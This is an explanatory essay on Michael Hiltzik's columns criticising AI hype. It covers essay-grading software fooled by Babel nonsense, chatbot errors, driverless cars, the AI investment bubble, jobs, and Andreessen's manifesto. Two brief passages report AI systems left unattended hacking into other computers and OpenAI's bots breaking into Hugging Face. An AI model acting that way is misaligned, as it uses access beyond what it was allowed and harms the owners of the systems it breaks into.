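# Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times columns on AI hype and AI doom

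## Who Michael Hiltzik is and what he counts as AI hype

Michael Hiltzik is an American journalist and historian who writes a business column for the Los Angeles Times. Since 2022 he has argued there that companies oversell artificial intelligence (AI) and that investors are paying for promises. He also thinks that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from what people are doing with AI now. He repeatedly criticizes AI hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence and are often made or spread by people who gain from them. He attributes much of this hype to anthropomorphism, the habit of describing machines as if they had human minds, with words such as "thinks", "learns" or "wants".

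### Career and books

Hiltzik joined the Los Angeles Times in 1981 as a financial writer and reported from New York, Nairobi and Moscow before he became a columnist. He and his colleague Chuck Philips shared the 1999 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for a series on corruption in the music industry. According to *1999 Pulitzer Prizes*, their subjects included a sham charity sponsored by the academy behind the Grammy Awards, illegal detoxification programs for wealthy celebrities, and a revival of payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records. In 2006 the paper cancelled his column and suspended him for posting online comments under false names, Talking Biz News reported in *LA Times biz columnist suspended, reassigned* (2006). The paper found no inaccurate reporting in the comments and gave him a column again in December 2008. Editors defended that decision in the Los Angeles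 Times' *Readers have questions about columnist's return* (2008).

Two of his books deal with how research gets paid for and who profits from it. *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) is a history of Xerox PARC, a California laboratory. According to MIT Technology Review, its scientists invented the first truly personal computer, the first graphical interface with windows, the laser printer and Ethernet networking between 1971 and 1979. Hiltzik interviewed the people involved and revised the popular story that Xerox squandered nearly all of these inventions while Apple and Microsoft profited. The Dutch magazine Computable singled out his correction of the belief that Xerox did nothing with them.

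Hiltzik's *Big Science* (2015) follows Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates subatomic particles. Westfall (2015) notes in her review that Hiltzik dates the birth of large-scale research to a single day in 1929. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Big Science*, Lawrence's postwar work outgrew the budgets of universities and philanthropic foundations, and only government could pay for it. Hiltzik points to the 1993 cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas as a sign of decline. The American Scholar's reviewer, in *It Takes a Laboratory*, was unconvinced and cited the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Genome Project as evidence that big science is thriving.

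### The column of October 7, 2022

Hiltzik set out his case against AI hype in *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, published less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public. The column opens with Optimus, a humanoid robot that Elon Musk had introduced a week earlier at Tesla's annual "AI Day". The robot walked gingerly, waved its arms and held a watering can over some plant boxes. Several hundred engineers applauded, many hoping for a job at Tesla, and Musk promised "a future where there is no poverty". Hiltzik's later columns mostly follow the same pattern.

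Specialists were less impressed. Christian Hubicki, a roboticist at Florida State University, called it "not mind-blowing", and Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Hiltzik that the event was "quite the dud". Musk had not explained what the robot was for. Hiltzik never defines hype in one line, but he lists what he and Shneiderman disliked in the demonstration: the humanoid packaging, the extravagant promises, the self-interested promoter, and the suggestion that AI can outdo people without human guidance. The example is well chosen because readers don't need a theory of machine minds to see how far watering plants is from abolishing poverty, and Musk didn't explain how the robot would get from one to the other.

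Hiltzik then turns from the robot to language, drawing on two computer scientists. On the day of the Tesla event, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) published *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which lists ways news stories mislead readers about AI. They had reviewed more than 50 articles from five publications, according to their accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. Sayash Kapoor told Hiltzik that people say AI "is grading your homework" but would never say "the truck is driving on the road". In his view, AI is just another tool, and the odd grammar hides the people who built it and use it.

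The comparison with the truck is weaker than it sounds. English speakers say that a truck hit a wall or that a thermostat turned the heating on, and nobody thinks the thermostat has a mind. "Learning" is also a technical term in computer science for adjusting a program's settings to fit data. Such verbs are a problem when they give readers a false belief, as they do in the checklist's best examples. In 2019, the New York Times wrote that a grading product called Bakpax "teaches itself how to score", but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the software compared students' answers with correct answers that people had fed into it.

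Whether their first pitfall, describing AI as acting without human supervision, is a mistake depends on what current systems can do. In 2022 that description was nearly always wrong. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Hiltzik (2026) still blamed misleading metaphors for public alarm, but he also reported that human managers had apparently left AI systems unattended while the systems hacked into other computers. People were responsible for that, as he insists, but the systems still acted without supervision, and a reporter who said so in 2026 would have been accurate.

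The column's medical example comes from the same checklist. In 2019, CNN ran a story under a headline suggesting that AI may be as effective as specialists at diagnosing disease, and described a technique that used computing power "to emulate human intelligence". Hiltzik repeats Kapoor's complaint about that phrase and adds that the success covered only a narrow range of diseases. He left out the most damaging fact, which is that the study behind the story found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* records this finding, and CNN put an expert's warning about the problem near the end of its story. Poor evidence is a more serious problem than poor wording because it leaves readers unable to tell whether the tools work.

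Hiltzik next complains that promoters extrapolate from one accomplishment to a limitless future in which every remaining obstacle is "magically solved". He cites Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had written on Facebook that nobody yet had a method by which machines could learn how the world works, as babies do, and that the solution was "not just around the corner". Hiltzik is right that one success does not guarantee the next, but that doesn't establish how fast progress will come. LeCun described a gap in what researchers knew in 2022, which could close slowly, quickly or never.

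Kapoor suspected that some researchers hide the human ingenuity behind their systems because a breakthrough attracts investors and publicity, much as the words "dot-com" and "crypto" once did. The New York Times story on Bakpax shows the danger of trusting people with something to gain. The reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and borrowed from the firm's publicity material, and the product shut down in May 2022.

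### The essay graders

Hiltzik follows only one example from claim to refutation: software that marks student essays. "Some years ago", he writes, a study purported to show that machines and people gave similar grades. He doesn't name the study, but the description fits a 2012 paper by Mark Shermis, then a dean of education at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then challenged the paper, as Inside Higher Ed reported. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024) objects that the two never defined the quality they were measuring, and that half of their samples were one-paragraph answers instead of essays.

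In 2014 Perelman then attacked the software directly. He and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or Babel, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense. Perelman recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the work took four weekly meetings. A typical sentence, preserved in Perelman's *BABEL Generator*, reads, "The reply to this query is that knowledge is vehemently and boisterously contemporary." All four grading programs the team could access gave such essays high marks.

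The trick worked because the graders measured proxies, countable features that tend to accompany good writing. E-rater, the program that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) used on the Graduate Record Examination, estimated richness of vocabulary from the rarity and length of the words, and organization from the number of paragraphs and their average length. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, which a decorator can fill by the foot.

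He submitted 38 Babel essays to the practice website for the exam, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. Length explained much of the difference. All but two of the top-scoring essays were 950 to 999 words long, and the four shortest essays received the four lowest scores. Perelman adds that Shermis himself had run the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early grading programs and got only 2s and 3s.

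Hiltzik concludes that Babel showed machine grading "couldn't tell the difference between gibberish and cogent writing". That is a fair description of those four programs, but it does not settle the original study's claim, which was about agreement with human markers on essays that students had actually written. The education writer Stephen Downes argued at the time that the software could still reproduce professors' marks on real work even if the Babel papers were gibberish. Perelman answers that students can learn the same tricks, and that test-preparation companies already teach them. ETS researchers reported in 2018 that they could now flag Babel essays, but by Perelman's reading of their data, the updated e-rater still gave the nonsense middling to high scores, including almost all 5s on one type of essay. Hiltzik mentions neither Downes's objection nor the ETS work, although both were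 available to him and the ETS work would, on balance, have helped his case.

He also quotes Perelman's joke that the emperor might get some clothes "in 200 years", which is also a prediction, but one of almost no progress. Twelve years after Babel, Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a grader built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. They took 545 short answers from a test of personal and professional skills, altered them and had the system score them again on a scale from 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82, whereas in an earlier neural system it had raised marks by almost a point on a six-point scale. Answers to the wrong question lost many marks. Some gaming still worked, since adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental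 raised the average to 3.28.

These answers averaged 54 words, and the researchers did not try Babel-style prose. An education blogger did, using the free version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*, on the blog Curmudgucation, reprints replies in which ChatGPT called one passage "semantically unstable" and objected that brains do not receive neutrinos. E-rater never caught such problems. But ChatGPT also praised the "philosophical ambition" of a text that had no author, and rewrote the nonsense as smooth paragraphs about war and Europe. Together, the two tests suggest that the crude weakness Hiltzik described is mostly gone, but that a subtler one remains, in that newer systems tend to supply meaning where none exists.

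### His advice to readers, and his own sources

Hiltzik ends the column with advice on how to avoid being duped. Much of it comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who warns against the "sleight of hand" of treating something in the form of a human product as equivalent to that product. Hiltzik applies this to claims that AI has written nonfiction, software or legal documents, saying the system copies the form but lacks the facts or specifications that would make the product work. The warning still suits legal briefs and nonfiction, where readers may not notice that a fluent page is false. It no longer suits software well, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. By October 2026 Hiltzik himself was describing how OpenAI's bots had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which requires code that works.

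Hiltzik tells readers to distrust words such as "magic" and "superhuman", and pictures of humanoid robots, "including, sadly, the illustration accompanying this article". Shneiderman adds that writers should make clear who programmed the computer to act. Readers should also check who is quoted, since Kapoor and Narayanan write that an article quoting mainly company people is "likely to be over-optimistic".

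"Likely" is the right word there, because a speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim but does not show that it is false. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the testing company whose grader they examined, so a reader who applied the rule mechanically would dismiss their study. That would be a mistake, because they describe their method, give margins of error and report the stock sentence that fooled their system. The companies that kept Perelman away from their products deserve more suspicion. Pearson refused him access because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work", and ETS, by his account, would let him back in only if it could review what he published.

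The column's closing motto, Bender's "Resist the urge to be impressed", is less useful. A reader who followed it would have been right about Optimus but would be wrong about any real advance, because it gives no way to tell the two apart. Hiltzik himself is more careful. He grants that the transformation of civilization that Musk predicts is theoretically possible, and writes that "no one knows where AI is heading".

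Hiltzik does not examine his skeptics in the same way. He gives their job titles and mentions that Shneiderman had published a book on human-centered AI that January, but he never asks whether a book or a reputation might influence their judgment. LeCun worked for a company with large AI ambitions. Bender later co-wrote a book on the subject with Hanna, *How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want*. These stakes are small compared with Musk's and do not make anyone wrong. The larger fault is that Musk is the only enthusiast Hiltzik quotes by name. He includes no defense from Shermis of his study and no reply to LeCun from a researcher who expected rapid progress.

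The habit persists in later columns. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* (Hiltzik, 2024), he faulted Parmy Olson's *Supremacy*, a book about the rivalry among AI developers. According to the headline, the book "fails to question whether AI is worth battling over". He has since quoted other experts against fears of extinction, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at Rand. He also draws on the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of inflated claims about driverless cars and chatbots. In *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, Hiltzik assures readers that Brooks is no Luddite because he co-founded the company iRobot, although he had treated Musk's robot business as a reason for suspicion.

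## His case that AI's abilities and investment value are oversold

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Hiltzik went beyond complaining about hype and predicted that the AI boom would disappoint users and cost investors dearly. In a 2023 column, he placed chatbots in a line of unfulfilled promises that included dot-com companies, cryptocurrency, driverless cars and the metaverse. He often argues in the same column that AI systems are unreliable, that their progress is stalling, and that investors will lose money.

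Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false, as his own list shows. Investors in dot-com companies lost fortunes after 2000, but the internet later did much of what its promoters had promised. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) names Amazon's Jeff Bezos, JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Sam Altman as executives who acknowledge an AI bubble while remaining optimistic about the technology. A system can also improve quickly and still be unreliable if it started out bad enough. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other two, but Hiltzik often writes as if it supported all three.

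### Chatbot errors

Hiltzik collected many examples of chatbot failure in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* (2024). Developers had tried for years, without success, to stop chatbots from hallucinating, or presenting false statements as fact. A marketing consultant had used AI for a trailer for Francis Ford Coppola's "Megalopolis", and the program invented hostile quotations about Coppola's earlier films and attributed them to critics who had liked those films. A New Zealand grocery chain's recipe bot suggested a drink of bleach and ammonia, a potentially deadly mixture. One chief executive said that a system his company used to summarize executives' promises to investment analysts was "60% right, 40% wrong".

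Hiltzik called that system "plainly worthless", and for that task he was probably right, because somebody would have to redo the work to find the wrong 40%. But the value of an unreliable system depends on how much work it takes to check its answers. Code is quick to test, so a programmer may get a lot out of a system that fails often, while a doctor who has to re-examine every patient gets very little.

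His statistics are more selective than his anecdotes. He cites a British study of 1,020 mammograms in which human experts found 18 cancers that an AI system had missed, while the system found only two that the humans had missed. This is strong evidence, but only about one system. He also cites a Boston Consulting Group experiment in which people who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to solve a business problem did 23% worse than a control group. The consultancy had chosen that problem because it expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. Hiltzik leaves out a second task, thinking up new products, on which people with GPT-4 did 40% better than those without it.

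Hiltzik relies on the roboticist Rodney Brooks to explain the errors. The paper printed his column about Brooks on January 8, 2026, as *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*. Brooks says that a language model has learned which word is likely to come next rather than facts about the world, so it produces "something that sounds like an answer". He would build models for particular fields, such as coding or hardware design, and put guardrails around them, since "More training doesn't make things better necessarily." His account explains why a chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong, but not how often a user should expect this to happen.

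*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measured this for questions that people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 of them, starting from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the same question. Most of the errors came from misreading images.

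The researchers built the test around known weaknesses, so the 86% figure doesn't measure everyday reliability, but it does support a milder version of what Hiltzik wrote in 2024. Small error rates also add up when a system works alone. If a task has twenty steps and the system gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete the whole task correctly only about two times in three, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Such a system can still be useful, but it needs supervision.

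### GPT-5 and the pace of progress

Hiltzik's claim that progress is stalling has held up much worse. In September 2024 he wrote that, according to some experts, chatbots were "getting dumber with every iteration", and noted that OpenAI had admitted GPT-4 did worse than its predecessors on some tasks. He went further on August 20, 2025, in a column printed the next day as *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash*. He wrote that the perception of AI as relentlessly advancing toward superhuman intelligence "came to a screeching halt" on August 7, when OpenAI released its long-awaited GPT-5, which he said "was a bust".

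Hiltzik judged GPT-5 against OpenAI's promises that it would put competitors to shame and launch a revolution. That is a fair way to judge a company's publicity, but we can learn little from it about how fast the field is moving, because a product can fall short of its advertising and still be better than its predecessor, and other companies were building models too.

AI progress over the following year went against Hiltzik's case. Benjamin Todd, a writer more bullish about AI than most, had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that they reached 94% by September. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies, whom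 Hiltzik trusts least, had been slightly too optimistic.

Some of the predictions Hiltzik takes from Brooks concern robots, and a mathematics benchmark can't show progress there. Brooks doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He doesn't expect one with any real idea of its own existence in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050, when he would be 95. Nobody can score these predictions yet, and they have less to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI) than Hiltzik's columns suggest. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and a program could do that without a body or a dog's loyalty.

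Brooks's record is also less impressive than Hiltzik makes it sound. In *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), Hiltzik says Brooks's predictions have "held up very well". In 2018, Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and Hiltzik counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But Brooks hadn't said what the next big thing would be, and large language models are a product of deep learning.

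The same column closes with Brooks's warning that there "may be yet another AI winter" soon. An AI winter is a period when the field loses funding and interest. Almost three years later, that winter had not come. In mid-2026, Brooks retired his long tables of dated forecasts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He explained that few dates were left to check and that many things had "gone in different directions" from what everyone had expected.

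### Driverless cars

Hiltzik has written about driverless cars often enough that readers can compare his judgment with what happened. In January 2024 he reported many broken promises. Carmakers and ride-hailing firms had said as late as 2017 that self-driving cars would be available by 2022, and Elon Musk had predicted in 2015 that a fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018. Authorities had recently ordered Cruise, a General Motors company, to take its robotaxis off the streets of San Francisco. Brooks had taken almost 40 rides with Cruise, during one of which the car froze in an intersection in the path of an oncoming vehicle. Hiltzik quoted Brooks's verdict that "there are no self driving cars deployed", and called Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, "a money pit" for its owner, Alphabet.

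He was right about the missed dates and about Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors gave up on in December 2024. Waymo did much better. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company has an obvious interest in a favorable result, but its service is now too large to count as an unfulfilled promise.

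In January 2026, however, Hiltzik was still writing that "the march to full self-driving cars has stalled". His best evidence was a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Traffic lights went dark, Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation faster than its staff could answer, and stranded robotaxis clogged intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers to rescue stuck cars, for example when a passenger has left a door ajar. This time Hiltzik asked the company for a reply and printed it. Waymo said its staff can choose among paths the car proposes but cannot drive it remotely.

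This dispute is partly about definitions. Brooks complains that companies have quietly changed the meaning of "self-driving", which once ruled out "a remote driver offering control inputs". A person who picks one of several routes for a car that can't choose is helping the car without driving it. Hiltzik applies a stricter test, Level 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which requires a car to drive itself in all conditions. Waymo operates at Level 4, where a car needs no human driver but works only in certain areas and conditions. A taxi company could serve whole cities safely for decades without reaching Level 5, so the absence of Level 5 cars doesn't show that progress has stalled.

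Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, proposes a more useful measure, the rate at which humans have to intervene. A falling rate would let the company add cars much faster than staff, but if the rate stays flat, every expansion needs more people in the control room, and the business may never become profitable.

Later events gave Hiltzik some support. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). These failures fit Brooks's argument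 that the last part of a technical problem is often the hardest. They don't show that the technology had stopped improving, nor do they show whether Waymo is still a money pit.

### Whether investors are in a bubble

Hiltzik has announced the end of the AI boom at least twice. In September 2024, shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had fallen more than 22% from their June peak, and the company had just lost $279 billion of market value in a day, a record for a US stock. He took this as a sign that the bubble was deflating. He quoted Goldman Sachs analysts who expected over $1 trillion of spending on AI "with so far little to show for it". He also cited the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who forecast that AI would add only about 0.5% to US productivity and 1% to gross domestic product over ten years. That forecast still has years to run, but Nvidia's shares recovered and were reaching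 record highs in the summer of 2026, as Tangermann (2026) notes in *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now*.

AI companies soon had large sales. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, while professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

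But an investment bubble is a rise in asset prices that later earnings cannot justify, and annualized revenue doesn't measure earnings. It projects recent sales over a full year without subtracting what the company spent to make them. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports estimates of spending on AI infrastructure as high as $800 billion a year. Comparing that with $100 billion of revenue is rough, since much of the spending comes from companies with other large businesses, and data centers earn money for years. Still, the buildout clearly depends on future sales. Nvidia's revenue doesn't settle the matter either, because it is largely other companies' spending on AI, which they may not earn back.

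The price an investor pays matters as much as the company's growth. A company that doubles its sales can still disappoint shareholders who bought at a price that assumed sales would triple. *Rick on CNN* (Newman, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at around $1.1 trillion the day after its first public share sale on November 19, 2026. Anthropic would need annual profits of about $55 billion to earn 5% a year on that price.

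Good technology can also enrich its users more than its makers. Landymore reports that many businesses, alarmed by the cost of AI coding tools, have capped their spending or moved some of the work to cheaper Chinese models. Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October after its search advertising grew more slowly than predicted, partly because the company was struggling to make money from AI search.

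The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 10% in the week of Anthropic's debut, NPR reported in *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). By Newman's figures, it was then 18% below its peak, and an index of chip companies had fallen 38% since October 6. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN, "It's already a bubble." Newman disagreed that it was bursting, noting that the Nasdaq fell 78% in the dot-com bust and didn't regain its 2000 peak until 2015. He added that the big data-center companies are profitable this time. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* that the consultancy Capital Economics expected further falls, while Goldman Sachs stood by its forecast.

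Hiltzik may yet turn out to be right about the crash. Tangermann writes that by November 20 the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for 2026. It was still higher than on the day in August 2025 when Hiltzik told readers to get ready, so anyone who sold then had missed a rise. Neither of his headlines gave a date, which makes his warnings hard to prove wrong. The reasons for the selloff were also different from his. One analyst Tangermann quotes pointed out that the buildout "still needs vast amounts of funding just as financing costs are rising". Debt can bring down share prices even while the models keep improving, so a crash would not show that he had been right about GPT-5.

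### Jobs

Hiltzik seems at first to have reversed himself on jobs. In his October 2022 column, he cited experts who doubted that AI would cause mass job losses. His January 2024 column links to an earlier piece whose headline gives "Not on your life" as the answer to whether AI will make jobs obsolete and lead to human extinction. That September, he argued that chatbots made so many errors that companies might have to hire people to check the chatbots' work. By October 2026, he was listing job losses among the "real, present-day harms" of the AI industry.

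These statements can all be true. A manager who believes the sales pitch, or wants an excuse for cuts, may lay off someone whose job a machine can't do. Hiltzik probably means this, since he tends to blame people instead of machines. But he doesn't say so in these columns, and he made his 2026 remark in passing and gave no figure. His opponents clearly changed. In the earlier columns he was answering promoters who said that machines would replace workers. In 2026 he was answering people who feared extinction, and job losses gave him a more immediate harm to point to. If he now thinks that AI is doing the work of the people who lost their jobs, he needs to withdraw his 2024 argument about hiring checkers.

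The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 favors the experts he cited in 2022. Employers blamed AI for only 4.5% of the layoffs they announced in 2025 and 7% of those in January 2026, according to Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026). Even those shares may be too high, since the forecasting firm Oxford Economics doubted that companies were replacing workers with AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

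The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. A paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, described by HSJ Chronicle (2026), found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no such decline among more experienced workers in the same occupations. This is consistent with the unemployment figures, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labor force. Unemployment statistics by occupation also classify people by their last job, which leaves out graduates who have never had one. If Hiltzik had these young workers in mind, he had a case, though a much narrower one than "job losses" suggests.

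Some of the AI promoters Hiltzik argued against have since backed away from their predictions. Altman said in 2026 that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse", according to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, now says it will take over large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level within twelve to eighteen months.

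## Andreessen's manifesto and the interests behind AI claims

Hiltzik often explains inflated claims about AI by asking who gains from them. In his January 2026 column on Rodney Brooks, he blamed exaggerated promises about cars, robots and chatbots on "promoters, marketers and true believers". That October, Hiltzik told readers to worry about the humans behind AI systems. But true believers would make the same promises without being paid, so financial interest can't explain everything people say about AI.

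*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is a good test of this kind of explanation. Andreessen stands to make a great deal of money if governments accept his conclusions, but he also gives reasons for them, which readers can judge without knowing what he owns.

### Andreessen and his firm

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 while he was at the University of Illinois. He then founded the browser company Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. Such firms buy stakes in young companies and hope that a few become very valuable. The firm invests in AI, cryptocurrency, health and financial technology, among other fields. According to Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta for years.

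The founders are open about wanting lighter regulation. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat" to technology startups. That same month they backed Donald Trump for president. On their podcast they described themselves as the world's largest crypto investors and complained that Gensler, then the top US securities regulator, had ignored at least half a dozen requests for a meeting. Masnick concludes that they wanted access and power more than they wanted to protect AI.

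Andreessen posted the manifesto on the firm's website on October 16, 2023. It has 5,200 words and repeats the phrase "We believe" 113 times, by Fortune's count (2023). Five days later the firm's founders discussed it on their podcast, in the episode *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (2023). The manifesto is therefore both a statement of Andreessen's own philosophy and publicity for his business.

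### Growth and markets

Andreessen starts from the claim that everything good depends on economic growth. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. Most economists would accept something close to this.

Andreessen then makes the much stronger claim that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. He cites the Green Revolution as the solution to starvation, electric lighting as the solution to darkness, and vaccines as the solution to pandemics. A list of solved problems can't show that every problem has a solution, and this list overstates some of the successes. Hunger still kills people, and COVID-19 had killed millions by the time he wrote.

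Andreessen takes his case for markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about what people need and what things cost is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices bring together this knowledge, which a central planner could never fully collect. This is a strong argument against planning a whole economy but a weaker account of where new technology comes from. The internet, another success Andreessen cites, grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid for, and he worked on Mosaic at a publicly funded research center. Hiltzik's *Big Science* tells a similar story about postwar physics, which only government could afford.

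Andreessen's answer to this is that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research, welfare programs and national defense. That is a sound response to anyone who wants to abolish markets, but it also implies that someone other than private investors has to choose and fund some of the research.

The manifesto answers suspicion about profits most directly by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates. Andreessen infers that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". But the figure is an average over many past innovations, so it can't show that any particular product does more good than harm. It also doesn't remove the investor's motive, since 2% of a trillion dollars is $20 billion.

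The estimate is also awkward for AI investors. At its November 2026 value, Anthropic would need $55 billion in annual profit to give shareholders a 5% return. If the estimate held for Anthropic, its technology would have to create about $2.75 trillion of value every year to produce that profit.

### Wages

Andreessen gives two reasons for denying that technology destroys jobs. The first is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because nobody has time to do it all. He writes that in a properly free market this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The principle does imply that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't determine what they will earn. If a company can run a machine for a dollar an hour, it won't pay a person much more than that for the same work.

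His second reason is that wages follow marginal productivity, meaning what one additional worker adds to output. Technology raises productivity, he argues, so it must raise wages. This confuses marginal productivity with average output per worker, which can rise without it. A warehouse full of robots may ship far more goods per employee yet gain almost nothing from hiring another worker. Andreessen can point to 300 years of rising wages, and the layoff figures for 2025 and early 2026 showed little sign that AI had broken the pattern. But past wages can't settle the underlying dispute, which is whether AI will keep complementing most workers, as earlier machines did, or eventually replace them at nearly everything.

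### Delay as murder

The manifesto's harshest passage is about AI. Andreessen believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". He names car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix.

Andreessen may well be right about cars. If Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is accurate, keeping its cars off a city's streets will lead to more injuries. His main historical example, nuclear power, also supports him. He blames the halt in nuclear plant construction on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have, so that caution probably led to more deaths.

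Andreessen's claim that any delay causes deaths is too broad. Drug regulators know that a long trial leads to deaths if the drug works and prevents them if the drug is poisonous, and nobody can tell which until the trial ends. AI systems that can help find cures can also help break into a hospital's computers. Whether a particular delay leads to deaths depends on the system and on what people learn during the delay, and Andreessen discusses neither.

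He is just as sweeping about his opponents, describing a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Trust and safety, the work of keeping fraud, threats and abuse off online platforms, has little in common with wanting a smaller economy, which is also on the list. The list includes "risk management" too, though the same web page ends with a long legal notice warning that investors in the firm's funds could lose everything.

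### What a motive can show

Andreessen's best defense against the objection that he has a financial interest in AI is a passage he quotes from Adam Smith, who wrote that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest rather than kindness. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that a venture capitalist profits from AI as long as his customers benefit too.

This works for goods that buyers can judge, because a customer who gets bad meat can go to another butcher, but it works much less well for advice about public policy. If the butcher announces that meat inspections cause deaths, his customers can't test that claim by buying his meat, and he gains if they believe him whether or not it is true. In the notice under the manifesto, the firm makes a similar admission about cryptocurrency, saying that it is "acting in its own financial interest" and not necessarily in that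 of other people who hold the same tokens.

Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but he accuses failing institutions of "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding" and says that people who fear technology suffer from resentment. Financial interests, whether a safety researcher's salary or Andreessen's investments, don't show that a person's claims are wrong.

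A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI product works as advertised. If the company would praise the product whether or not it worked, its praise isn't evidence either way, and the reader's estimate should stay at 30%. Now suppose an independent tester approves 90% of products that work and 10% of those that don't. The tester's approval should raise the estimate to about 79%. By the same logic, admissions against interest deserve more weight than boasts. Readers have more reason to trust Andreessen when he grants that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines take some choices away from people than when he calls AI a "universal problem solver".

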